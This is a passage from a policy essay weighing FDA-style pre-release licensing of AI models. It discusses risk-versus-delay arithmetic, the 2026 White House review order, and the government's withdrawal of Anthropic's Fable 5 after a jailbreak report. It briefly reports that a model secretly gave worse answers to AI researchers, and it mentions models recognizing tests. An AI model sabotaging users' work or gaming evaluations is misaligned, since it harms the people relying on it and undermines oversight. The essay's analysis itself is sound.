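Bostrom also considers tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail. The tests are crude and usually can't distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one, but people still do better by using the results to decide when to launch than by choosing a date in advance. In one scenario, testing lengthens the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduces the risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent. In another, it shortens the average wait by two years because safe systems pass early, though the average risk at launch is slightly higher. This is the paper's best argument for a license over a fixed pause, if the agency really would approve a model that passed. Bostrom thinks such a rule might in theory be better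 than a ban, but doubts that anyone could write precise enough criteria.

### How much is wealth worth?

AI could also make people much richer. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for that. The economist assumes that without AI, incomes grow by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. With it, incomes grow by 10 percent. A year of life is worth about six times what the average American spends in a year. Society should use the AI if

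(1 − risk of extinction) × value of the future with AI > value of the future without it

The answer depends on how quickly the benefit of extra money shrinks as people get richer. In the first row of the table, each doubling of income makes people happier by about the same amount. In the second row, each doubling adds half as much happiness as the one before, and in the third, a quarter as much. The other columns give the largest risk worth taking.

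| Value of each further doubling of income | AI only speeds up growth | AI also halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|
| About the same | 35% | 57% |
| Half as much | 4.9% | 29% |
| A quarter as much | 1.9% | 26.5% |

In the second row, even infinite wealth would justify an extinction risk of only about 7 percent, because more wealth adds little for people who already have everything they want. Longer lives make a much larger difference. Jones explains that medical progress and extinction are "in the same units", since both are measured in lives.

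When the future gets more weight, the acceptable risk in the second row falls to 3 percent if AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't help people live longer. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent, because all future generations get the longer lives too. Jones's result seems to contradict *Astronomical Waste* only because the two papers consider different choices. Jones assumes that a society which turns AI down will never get its benefits, while Bostrom assumed in 2003 that a delay only postpones them, so future generations lose very little.

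That makes Jones's percentages a poor guide to licensing, which is meant to delay a model until it is safe. Jones acknowledges that waiting might be better if it lowered the risk, and that many people consider extinction worse than the same number of separate deaths. Houlden's *"The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk"* (2024) extended Jones's model to include pauses. A coding error affected the original results, and a corrected version posted in August 2025 recommends pausing in some cases.

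Governments could also spend money on safety without delaying anything. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. Jones (2025) concludes in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* that spending at least 1 percent of national income a year would be justified in most of the cases he considers, even with no weight on future generations. If that money made AI safer without slowing it down, a delay would add less safety.

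### Values, risks and whether delay works

Bostrom's 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, angered people who had learned from his earlier work to put humanity's survival first. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the position abhorrent in present circumstances. In an online discussion of the paper, one critic imagined everyone alive becoming infertile but otherwise living out happy lives. Almost any politician would call that a catastrophe, the critic argued, so it is wrong to count only existing people. A defender cited a survey in which people asked directly about human extinction did not find it uniquely bad. Bostrom replied that the paper explores one moral view, as *Astronomical Waste* had explored another, and that governments in practice give little weight to people in the distant future.

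Better forecasts would not settle this disagreement, because it is about values. But it explains little of the dispute between Barnett and Kokotajlo, who accepted the same 0.7 percent. In 2026 Barnett wrote that he would gladly delay AI by a year to cut the risk of extinction by ten points, but would not delay it by a decade to cut the risk by one. Both answers fit the formula, which requires a cut of 0.7 points to justify a year's delay and 7 points to justify a decade's. (He estimates that a decade's delay would lose nearly a billion lives. Today's death rate gives about 600 million.) Kokotajlo could accept both answers too, but he expects a well-timed delay of a year to cut the risk by ten points or more.

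They disagree partly about the size of the risk. If it is only about 10 percent, a year's pause would have to remove almost all of it to achieve the reduction Kokotajlo expects. But they disagree more about whether delay makes AI safer at all. Barnett argues that aircraft, elevators and anesthesia became safer because people used them widely, found the faults and fixed them. On this view, stopping AI development would mostly stop people from learning how to make it safer. He also saw no evidence that the good behavior of current AI models was an elaborate deception.

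His examples show that real-world use teaches engineers things that laboratory tests miss. But the accidents he cites left plenty of survivors to learn from them, and aircraft have to pass safety tests before they can carry passengers. The AI break-ins of 2026, which companies disclosed after he wrote, support both sides. They showed that apparently well-behaved models could do serious harm, but people learned this by running the models.

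A delay could even increase the danger. Bostrom warns that a pause with an exemption for national security might move AI work into secret military projects. If chips and training methods kept improving during the pause, companies might also make a sudden leap when it ended. If either outcome raised the overall risk, no death rate would be low enough to justify the delay.

If a model has a 5 percent chance of killing everyone, a 90-day review has to remove only about one-thirtieth of that danger to justify the delay, even if AI would prevent all deaths. A review could easily do that by finding a serious fault and getting the company to fix it, but it might remove none of the danger if it repeated tests the model had learned to recognize.

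## What happened when the White House considered drug-style approval in 2026?

In May 2026 the White House came close to adopting a 90-day review of new AI models. President Trump dropped that plan, and on June 2 he signed a milder order that let companies volunteer their models for testing and explicitly created no licensing requirement. Ten days later his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. The models were available again within three weeks. By then officials had begun deciding who could use new frontier models, and by mid-October they had still not published the rules for those decisions.

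### "Just like an FDA drug"

In April, Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to a small group of partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The announcement alarmed some officials in an administration that had wanted as little AI regulation as possible, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*. Others were skeptical, including David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's chief AI adviser and still had influence. He suggested that Anthropic had a habit of raising false alarms. He later argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos, and praised OpenAI for making it widely available.

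The Commerce Department already had an office for testing models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In early May, CAISI announced agreements to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* reports that CAISI had carried out 40 evaluations. It had about 30 staff, compared with well over 10,000 at the FDA, and had received $30 million since 2024.

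On May 6 Kevin Hassett, the director of the White House's National Economic Council, told Fox Business that the administration was studying a possible executive order on models that might create security vulnerabilities. Companies would release them once they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Hassett was talking about hacking and did not say who would judge the proof. But under his wording, the company would have had the burden of proof, as it does under drug law.

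The White House backed away within hours. Susie Wiles, Trump's chief of staff, wrote that evening that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers", according to Bloomberg Government's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won’t Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026). The next day a senior official told Politico that Hassett's remarks had been "taken out of context a little bit" and that the White House wanted partnership with companies rather than regulation, as *White House distances itself from tighter AI regulation* (2026) reports.

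Drug-style approval also faced a legal problem, because Congress had given the FDA the power to block drugs but had passed nothing similar for AI. In the podcast *Scaling Laws, Rapid Response*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Ball (2026) discussed why the executive branch lacked clear authority to make vetting compulsory. Dean Ball is the former White House adviser who opposes AI regulation except for catastrophic risks.

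### From 90 days to 30

On May 19 the White House showed companies a draft order that asked them to submit certain frontier models for government review before release. Accounts differ on whether 90 days was the minimum or the maximum review period. Trump had invited technology executives to a signing on May 21, but he postponed it indefinitely that day, as Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune*. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he told reporters. He was worried about losing America's lead over China.

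SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Politico attributed the change of mind to opposition from Sacks, Elon Musk and Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg. OpenAI reportedly supported the draft, although Sam Altman had told senators a year earlier that requiring approval before release would be disastrous.

Trump then surprised the industry by signing a narrower version on June 2. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits Sacks with getting the review period cut to 30 days and keeping the scheme voluntary when others wanted to make it mandatory. He and Hassett's deputy, Ryan Baasch, also pushed for a clause ruling out licensing.

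*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies until August 1 to design the scheme. They were to develop classified tests of how well a model can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A company could ask whether its model was covered. If it was, the company could give the government access for up to 30 days before giving the model to other "trusted partners", whom they would choose together.

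This is much less than the FDA does. The order sets no standard that a model must meet, and the review doesn't end in a decision to approve or refuse the model. The order also doesn't cover biological weapons or loss of human control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that important models could escape review if their developers declined to take part, and that the order provides no new money.

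However, the order could allow longer delays than the 30-day figure suggests. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long they can have it before the public does. It also sets no deadline for deciding whether a model is covered.

Under the clause that Sacks wanted, nothing in that section authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", but the clause does not stop officials from using another law to block a model. Under another clause, the order gives nobody any rights they can enforce in court. An article in Just Security argued that judges would quickly strike down a compulsory permit system that Congress had not authorized. That is probably right, but officials did not need a general permit system to take one model off the market.

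### The withdrawal of Fable

On June 9, while agencies were still designing the voluntary scheme, Anthropic released two versions of a new model. Mythos 5 went to a small number of partners working on cyberdefense. Fable 5 went to everyone, with extra safeguards that included classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch for dangerous requests and block them. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a general release of such a model.

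Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way past some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report. Officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Dario Amodei resisted, according to a Politico report cited in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). On the evening of June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from letting any foreign national use either model.

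Export controls normally restrict what Americans can send abroad, but this order also covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, which made the order a complete recall. Restricting foreigners was an odd response to a jailbreak, since an American criminal could have used the same trick.

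The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the most likely basis was a 2018 law that lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a license for certain exports. The department has regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never so broadly. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog considers export law a poor fit for this case. The Biden administration had planned a new export category covering the files that contain AI models, but Trump's Commerce Department scrapped it in May 2025.

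Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. It told reporters that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", according to the British broadcaster LBC. It later gave its technical case in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the code.

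Anthropic had a strong interest in this conclusion, but it named the models, so others with the Amazon report could check. If the conclusion is right, withdrawing Fable did little to keep this particular ability from attackers. Officials could still have had reason to worry, because a method that gets past the safeguards for a harmless task might also work for a dangerous one, and they had only days to find out.

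The two sides settled through negotiation rather than in court. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick while Amodei stayed in the background, and people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that this had reduced friction. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bove notes that the risk of the government switching off its products could have hindered the sale. On June 26 the government allowed more than 100 American companies and federal agencies to use Mythos 5. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable returned the next day.

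Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless programming requests. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help writing a voluntary industry standard. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both the old and new safeguards were extremely strong. If so, the original safeguards passed the government's technical review after the government had already taken the model off the market.

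The dispute arose partly because nobody had agreed on how bad a jailbreak must be to require action. Anthropic began drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate jailbreaks by how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they help with, how much work they take to use, and how easily people can find them. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure.

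### OpenAI waits for a green light

On June 26, without being ordered to, OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of releasing it to everyone as planned. It announced that it was doing so at the government's request, and it told the government who the partners were. On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes both events.

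Between those dates, Sriram Krishnan, the White House's departing AI adviser, told the *Financial Times* that "there will not be an FDA for AI." He said an agency requiring companies to hire a team of lawyers before releasing a model was "never, never going to happen under President Trump", according to PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026).

Krishnan was right that there was no such agency, but OpenAI was then waiting for officials to let it release a product. Ball had predicted this outcome when Trump signed the order, and wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that the voluntary scheme had turned out to be compulsory preapproval. According to Constantin's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026), by mid-July the administration was also choosing which companies could use new models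 from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The agencies finished the voluntary framework by their August 1 deadline. On August 4 White House staff went over it with companies, including the chipmaker Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part would see the details. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, summarizing a *Wall Street Journal* story, reported that officials had also told CAISI to stop publishing reports on its model reviews while the government put the order into effect.

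There seems to be less reason to keep secret the rules on who must be tested, and for how long, than to keep secret some of the test questions, which companies could train their models to pass. A small company that has not seen the framework cannot tell whether its next model will be covered, and developers of open models, which anyone can download, were largely left out of the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). By September, a coalition of groups from the left and right was calling for the framework to be published.

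The framework was still unpublished when Conner reviewed the scheme on October 13 in *The Many Open Questions* (2026). Outsiders did not know which models it covered or whether participating companies could share their models with foreign governments. New models have continued to come out. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 to the public on September 1 and limited Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Because neither the rules nor the test results are public, outsiders cannot judge whether the reviews have made any model safer.

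### Ball's country without an FDA

Ball wrote *Leviathan Waking* in June, while Fable was still unavailable. In his parable of a country with no FDA, the company that skipped the voluntary program argues that it is normal for a cancer drug that will save millions to put a few patients in the hospital. Officials hear only that people are in the hospital, and they ban the drug indefinitely. Nobody can tell whether the officials want the company to fix this side effect, fix all side effects, or apologize. Within a few weeks, the country goes from almost no drug regulation to extremely strict regulation.

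Ball meant the parable to resemble Anthropic's case, and it closely does, except that it makes the drug company look worse than the known facts make Anthropic look. Patients were hurt in the parable, whereas the Amazon report described what researchers had managed to do in a test.

Ball contrasts this with how the real FDA turns down a drug. Congress has listed the grounds for refusal, so the agency can't reject an application because officials dislike the company. It has to explain in writing what is wrong, and the company can appeal within the agency and then go to court. Ball thinks the FDA has many faults and does not want one for AI, but he argues that rules and procedures protect a company from the politicians of the day, and that Anthropic had no such protection.

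The FDA's protections are weaker in practice than they sound. The agency kept most of its rejection letters confidential for decades and began publishing large numbers of them only in 2025. Companies seldom sue over a rejection, partly because they need the agency's goodwill for their next drug. Still, a rejected company knows what it has to fix. Anthropic received an order whose reasons the public has never seen, probably under a law that exempts most such decisions from the usual procedures for challenging an agency in court.

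Ball doesn't think politicians should stay out of AI altogether. When Anthropic released Fable, it included a hidden safeguard that gave worse answers to people doing research on advanced language models. Users were furious, and Anthropic quickly changed course. Ball thinks politics handles a question like that well, because anyone can see that secretly sabotaging a customer's work is unfair. But judging how dangerous a jailbreak is takes time and technical knowledge. The officials who did it had little of either, and they already distrusted the company they were judging.

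One reader of Ball's essay asked what Anthropic should have done differently. It had briefed the government on Mythos for weeks. The reader argued that even if Anthropic had waited for the new scheme, testers could easily have missed the jailbreak, and officials might still have turned on the company once someone found it. This is a fair objection to the idea that pre-release review would have prevented the dispute. A proper procedure for recalls might have helped more. Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", in a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026).

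In June 2026 the government restricted AI releases without an approval law. This differed from both systems the FDA's critics usually compare, official approval and a market in which companies can sell what they like. Officials used a law written for other purposes against one company, and two weeks later they held back another with only a request. The delays were fairly short. Fable was unavailable for 19 days and OpenAI waited 12 days for its broad launch, both less than the 30 days in the order. The larger problem was that no company could know beforehand what would get its model blocked, or what it would have to do to get it back.

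This case is hard to generalize from because Anthropic's relations with the government were unusually bad. In February the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous weapons. The government also made a request to OpenAI, which had no such quarrel, and this suggests that the action against Fable was not motivated purely by a grudge. But the request came after the Anthropic order had drawn heavy criticism, and officials may have wanted to look consistent. Another administration might also have behaved differently.

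The episode also doesn't show that a formal agency would have done better. An agency with clear rules might have left Fable on sale while Anthropic fixed the safeguards, or it might have held the model back for months over a capability that older models already had.

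## What did opponents say about combining the two positions?

The free-market think tanks that led the opposition to AI licensing argued with senators, AI companies and the White House, and said little about Alexander or Mowshowitz. Rationalists had already noticed the tension in their community between criticizing the FDA and supporting AI regulation, as Aiyen did on LessWrong in 2022. Maxwell Tabarrok avoids this tension by opposing both kinds of regulator, and has also argued that surgery works well without the FDA.

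The think tanks did point to one politician with both views. After Kevin Hassett compared AI approval to drug approval in May 2026, the essay *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* quoted President Trump's own complaint that the FDA's process is "slow and burdensome".

Some critics of AI licensing don't compare it to drug regulation. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues question whether a government could run a licensing scheme for AI at all. Their objection applies equally whether one admires the FDA or wants to abolish it.

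### Would an AI agency have its own invisible graveyard?

In June 2023, three weeks after Sam Altman asked the Senate to require licenses for AI, Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson replied with *The Problem with AI Licensing & an “FDA for Algorithms”*. Chilson is the lawyer who later criticized Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published the post, as did the Federalist Society, a network of conservative and libertarian lawyers.

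Despite the title, they said almost nothing about the FDA's record with drugs. They even cited the FDA as one of the agencies that can already pull unsafe products off the market, and so as a reason not to create another. Their main argument was that Congress normally sets up an agency because a problem needs specialists, but AI requires different expertise in each field. Judging how the police should use AI takes knowledge of policing, and judging how a music service should use it takes knowledge of music, so an agency for all AI would end up regulating the whole economy.

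That is a good objection to an agency as broad as the one Andrew Tutt proposed in 2017. It is weaker against Anthropic's framework, which covers four dangers in a few companies' models. No existing regulator specializes in whether a model could escape its developer's control.

By 2026 the FDA's record on drugs had become the center of the argument. According to *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, AI regulators would fear blame, as FDA officials do, and would hold back useful models. The essay's examples include the beta-blocker deaths, though their number is doubtful, and the AIDS crisis, during which more than 1,000 patients and activists protested outside the FDA in 1988.

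A better example in the essay is genetic testing, because its product was also information. In November 2013 the FDA told 23andMe to stop selling health reports based on customers' saliva, though it could still tell them about their ancestry. In April 2017 the agency allowed reports on the risk of ten diseases. Critics can fairly ask whether an AI agency would have let chatbots answer medical questions by now.

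The essay also contrasts the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that an AI model typically lasts. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because most of those years go to research and trials, while the White House's draft order mentioned a review of 90 days. Still, if a company replaces each model after a year, a 90-day review could take away about a quarter of the model's time on sale.

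Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, makes a similar comparison with aircraft in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, noting that the Federal Aviation Administration takes five to nine years to review a new one. Amodei has named that agency as a model for AI regulation. But Anthropic's framework would not cause that delay, since a company could release an AI model the day it published its test results.

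### Which claims depend on AI being fairly safe?

Whether a delay kills more people than it saves depends on how dangerous the models are, and the think tanks say little about that. Thierer and Chilson mention "so-called existential risks" once, in a list of senators' fears. Reason, a libertarian magazine, quotes Thierer's remark that "America did not have a Federal Internet Agency", but that is a good argument only if AI is no more dangerous than the internet. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* reasonably asks regulators to count the benefits people lose while waiting, but it doesn't estimate the harm a review might prevent.

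By the earlier arithmetic, a 90-day delay to an AI that could prevent all deaths is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.17 percentage points. Someone who thinks the whole risk is smaller than that can accept the think tanks' argument, but someone who puts it near 20 percent, as Alexander does, has to reject it unless the review would barely reduce the risk.

Some critics think licensing would achieve almost nothing. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) points to hallucinations, the false statements that chatbots make with confidence. Developers can't predict or eliminate these errors even with full access to their models, so AEI argues that a government certificate would give at most a false sense of security. Castro adds that people could download capable models from abroad. Neither argument depends on AI being safe, and false reassurance would do more harm if AI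 is dangerous.

Castro accepts that fear of AI cyberattacks is legitimate, but he thinks the underlying problem is old, badly written software that criminals already exploit without AI. He would put the effort into repairing that software and give the government's testing center more money. This is sensible advice about hacking, but it offers less protection against an engineered disease, because nobody can make people immune to one in a few weeks.

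### Large companies and their smaller rivals

The claim that licensing favors large companies doesn't depend on the size of the danger. Large companies can pay lawyers and wait for an answer, while a startup may run out of money before it gets one. Thierer and Chilson add that an agency devoted to one industry comes to share that industry's dislike of surprises. Established companies help write the first rules, so the rules don't fit a newcomer with a different approach.

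Exempting small companies solves part of this problem, but Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* warns that it would give startups a reason to stay small enough to remain exempt.

People who expect a catastrophe may accept less competition, or even see an advantage in it, since fewer companies are easier to monitor. This is their biggest difference from ordinary critics of monopoly. But the remaining companies would also charge higher prices and have more political power, which they might use to weaken the rules.

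### Political favoritism

Castro asks readers to imagine the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic if the government could also have held up all the company's new models. He argues that laboratories would then put their effort into pleasing officials rather than building better products.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, also expects an approval agency to punish companies that the government dislikes. It thinks the temptation is especially strong with AI because models produce words and pictures, which politicians may want to control. This argument holds even if AI is very dangerous, because a government that favors some companies might approve their dangerous models and block a safe one from a company it dislikes.

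The order against Fable in June led some of these critics to defend the FDA by comparison. Cato still calls drug-style approval deeply flawed, but says such an agency at least has to decide on technical grounds, follow due process and answer to Congress. It considers the White House's informal system "somehow worse than a formal licensing process". *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, written within days of the order, compares the order to the FDA suddenly telling everyone to stop drinking milk and refusing to explain why.

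Both pieces end with a call for Congress to pass a law with clear standards for frontier models, without proposing a government veto over every release. This still differs greatly from Thierer and Chilson's advice in 2023 to rely mainly on existing agencies.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, agrees that favoritism is a danger. In his June 2026 essay, he wanted to limit the government's blocking power to four specific risks and to protect companies from arbitrary or political decisions. He and the critics disagree mainly about whether a law can contain the danger.

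### Free speech

Castro rejects the comparison with drugs because a drug acts on the body and a model supplies information. American law generally lets people publish without prior approval and punishes fraud or defamation afterwards. A narrow exception requires former national security officials to show the government their books before publication, and even that has caused years of disputes over delays and cuts. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* likewise suggests that requiring drug-style approval for "speech-generating tools" would be an unconstitutional prior restraint.

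It is unclear how AI licensing would fare in court. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If so, requiring a license to release the weights would be easier to defend than restricting what code people may write.

The size of the danger also matters. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine called *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case six months later, after similar information appeared elsewhere. A court might therefore let the government block one model that helps people build weapons, yet strike down a rule requiring permission for every model. The case also illustrates Castro's point about foreign models, because the ban was useless once somebody else had published similar information.

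### Anthropic's motives

Other critics think business interests are enough to explain Amodei's position, without any appeal to philosophy. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. On this view, Anthropic exaggerates the danger of AI so that the government will impose rules that Anthropic can afford and its rivals can't.

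People on both sides had money at stake. Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", said his investment firm owned part of it, according to Fortune (2025). Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI* points out that Sacks made much of his fortune by investing in technology companies. These interests are a reason to check both men's claims, but they don't show who is right.

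The argument resumed in August 2026, when the investor Gavin Baker said on Sacks's podcast that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic denied that Amodei had ever said so, and Amodei answered the broader charge in a long post on X.

Amodei wrote that people in Silicon Valley tend to equate regulation with regulatory capture, while many people elsewhere see it as protection against powerful companies. He found both views too simple. He argued that courts can seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people much better than mob justice does, and that a fair institution can spread power instead of concentrating it. He added that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and help smaller ones catch up, citing California's $500 million revenue threshold as an example.

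Sacks replied that any regulator would be "a DMV for AI" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). The Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues driving licenses in many states, is notorious for its long lines. Sacks predicted that models would be held up in a line too, and that China would pull ahead because it would not adopt the same limits. He also thought frontier AI was "too powerful to centralize".

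Kahn took Amodei's side. He noted that most people are glad somebody tests drivers, and that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. China also has stricter rules than the United States on labeling AI-generated content. The restaurants are a weak comparison, since opening one costs far less than training a frontier model, but Kahn is right that regulation and competition can coexist.

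Amodei's exemptions weaken the charge more for startups than for medium-sized rivals. If the required tests and reports cost $20 million a year, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would spend 4 percent of it on them. Anthropic, whose revenue had reached a yearly rate of $65 billion by August, would spend 0.03 percent. Rules that made the leading models pass harder tests would narrow this gap, as Amodei says he wants, though how much would depend on the details.

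The charge of self-interest can also become impossible to disprove if restrictions on Anthropic's rivals and restrictions on Anthropic itself both count as evidence for it. When the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable, *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?* suggested that this might help the company too, by setting a precedent for the licensing it wanted.

### The other half of Amodei's position

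Amodei asked for stricter rules on AI models and faster drug approval in the same essay, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported both requests. His critics have focused on the rules for models. For instance, the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that more AI regulation would entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors.

A suspicious reader could see the two requests as one business plan. Anthropic sells its AI to drug companies, and that AI would be worth more if the drugs it helped design reached patients sooner. An approval system for AI models could also delay Anthropic's competitors.

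This theory has problems. Faster drug approval would also help Anthropic's competitors. Google's parent company, for example, owns Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to design drugs. Anthropic's own models would have to pass the tests it proposes. Amodei also has a personal reason to want faster medical progress. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. None of this proves that his motives are pure, but Mowshowitz's writing shows that a person could hold both views without owning shares in Anthropic.

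*We Must Pace the Frontier*, which appeared in September, called for the leading companies to slow down. Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down, since they were the ones building the technology. But Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that he refused to support an exemption from antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He wanted the threat of lawsuits, rather than an approval process, to discipline the companies.

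Sacks's alternative depends on there being no catastrophe, because lawsuits can't recover more than a company is worth. Dean Ball gives the example of a $5 trillion cyberattack. Sacks doubts that the danger is that large, and told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* that public fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

Some people who want strict regulation also distrust Amodei. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects that Amodei is offering to set the pace while running the leading company. Noah (2026) argues in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI* that Trump is foolish to think no regulation is needed and that the solution should not come from Anthropic or OpenAI. Both see Amodei's interest as a reason for somebody else to write the rules. It doesn't support Sacks's view that there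 should be no approval process.

On November 30, Amodei published another set of proposals for Congress. Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's ideas had met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. However, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had both responded favorably to the September essay.

### People who think the FDA works

Defenders of the FDA see no inconsistency in wanting a similar agency for AI, because they don't accept that the FDA does more harm than good. Science-Based Medicine, a website where doctors criticize unproven treatments, rejects the claim that the agency kills more people than it saves and calls the libertarian arguments for that claim "outrageously deceptive". It also says that "right-to-try" laws, which let dying patients seek experimental drugs without the FDA's permission, have done nothing for those patients.

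Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, gives the fullest account of what the FDA achieved. His history of the agency, *Reputation and Power*, traces its influence mainly to its reputation for competence and vigilance. Alex Tabarrok, who helped spread the phrase "invisible graveyard", runs the blog Marginal Revolution with another economist. Even so, the blog's 2010 post *Reputation and Power, a new theory of the FDA* called Carpenter's book the most detailed study of a regulatory agency ever written.

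Carpenter's history suggests that disasters don't produce drug laws by themselves, contrary to the usual story. In 1962, Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill was struggling in Congress when his subcommittee leaked the story of Frances Kelsey and thalidomide to *The Washington Post*, which presented her as a heroine in July. President Kennedy gave her a medal in August, and the bill, which the FDA had helped draft, passed in October.

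A former FDA employee who reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk thinks the agency's most important power, which no law spells out, is deciding what evidence it will accept. Those decisions defined what "safe" and "effective" mean and how companies should test for them. Some companies were already running randomized trials before 1962, but the FDA's demands made them standard. The FDA also got companies to announce in advance what a trial would measure, which stops them from searching the results afterwards for something that looks good. The AI Now Institute makes a similar argument about AI companies and information.

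This is a real benefit, and the critics usually leave it out of their death tolls. But it does not show that a regulator needs a veto to produce knowledge. British researchers ran a randomized trial of the tuberculosis drug streptomycin in the 1940s, when Britain had no agency like the FDA, and the RECOVERY trial tested Covid drugs that doctors could already prescribe.

The reviewer also credits the FDA with helping China's drug industry. From 2015, China brought its drug rules closer to the FDA's with help from American experts, and Chinese drugs now make up 26 percent of global drug licensing deals, up from almost zero that year. However, the reforms were meant to make reviews faster as well as more rigorous, so an FDA critic could claim the same success.

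Public trust is harder to count as a lasting achievement. In 2000, 61 percent of Americans said the FDA did a good or excellent job of ensuring that drugs were safe and effective. By 2006, after the Vioxx scandal, only 36 percent did. The agency's reputation fell sharply again after the Covid vaccines arrived, even though they worked and came in record time.

The reviewer agrees with the critics, with qualifications, that the FDA has delayed treatments, been too cautious and made drug development needlessly expensive. But the agency has roughly doubled its staff since 2008 and now tells companies much more clearly what it expects. A person could agree with all of this and conclude that the FDA needed to be improved rather than abolished.

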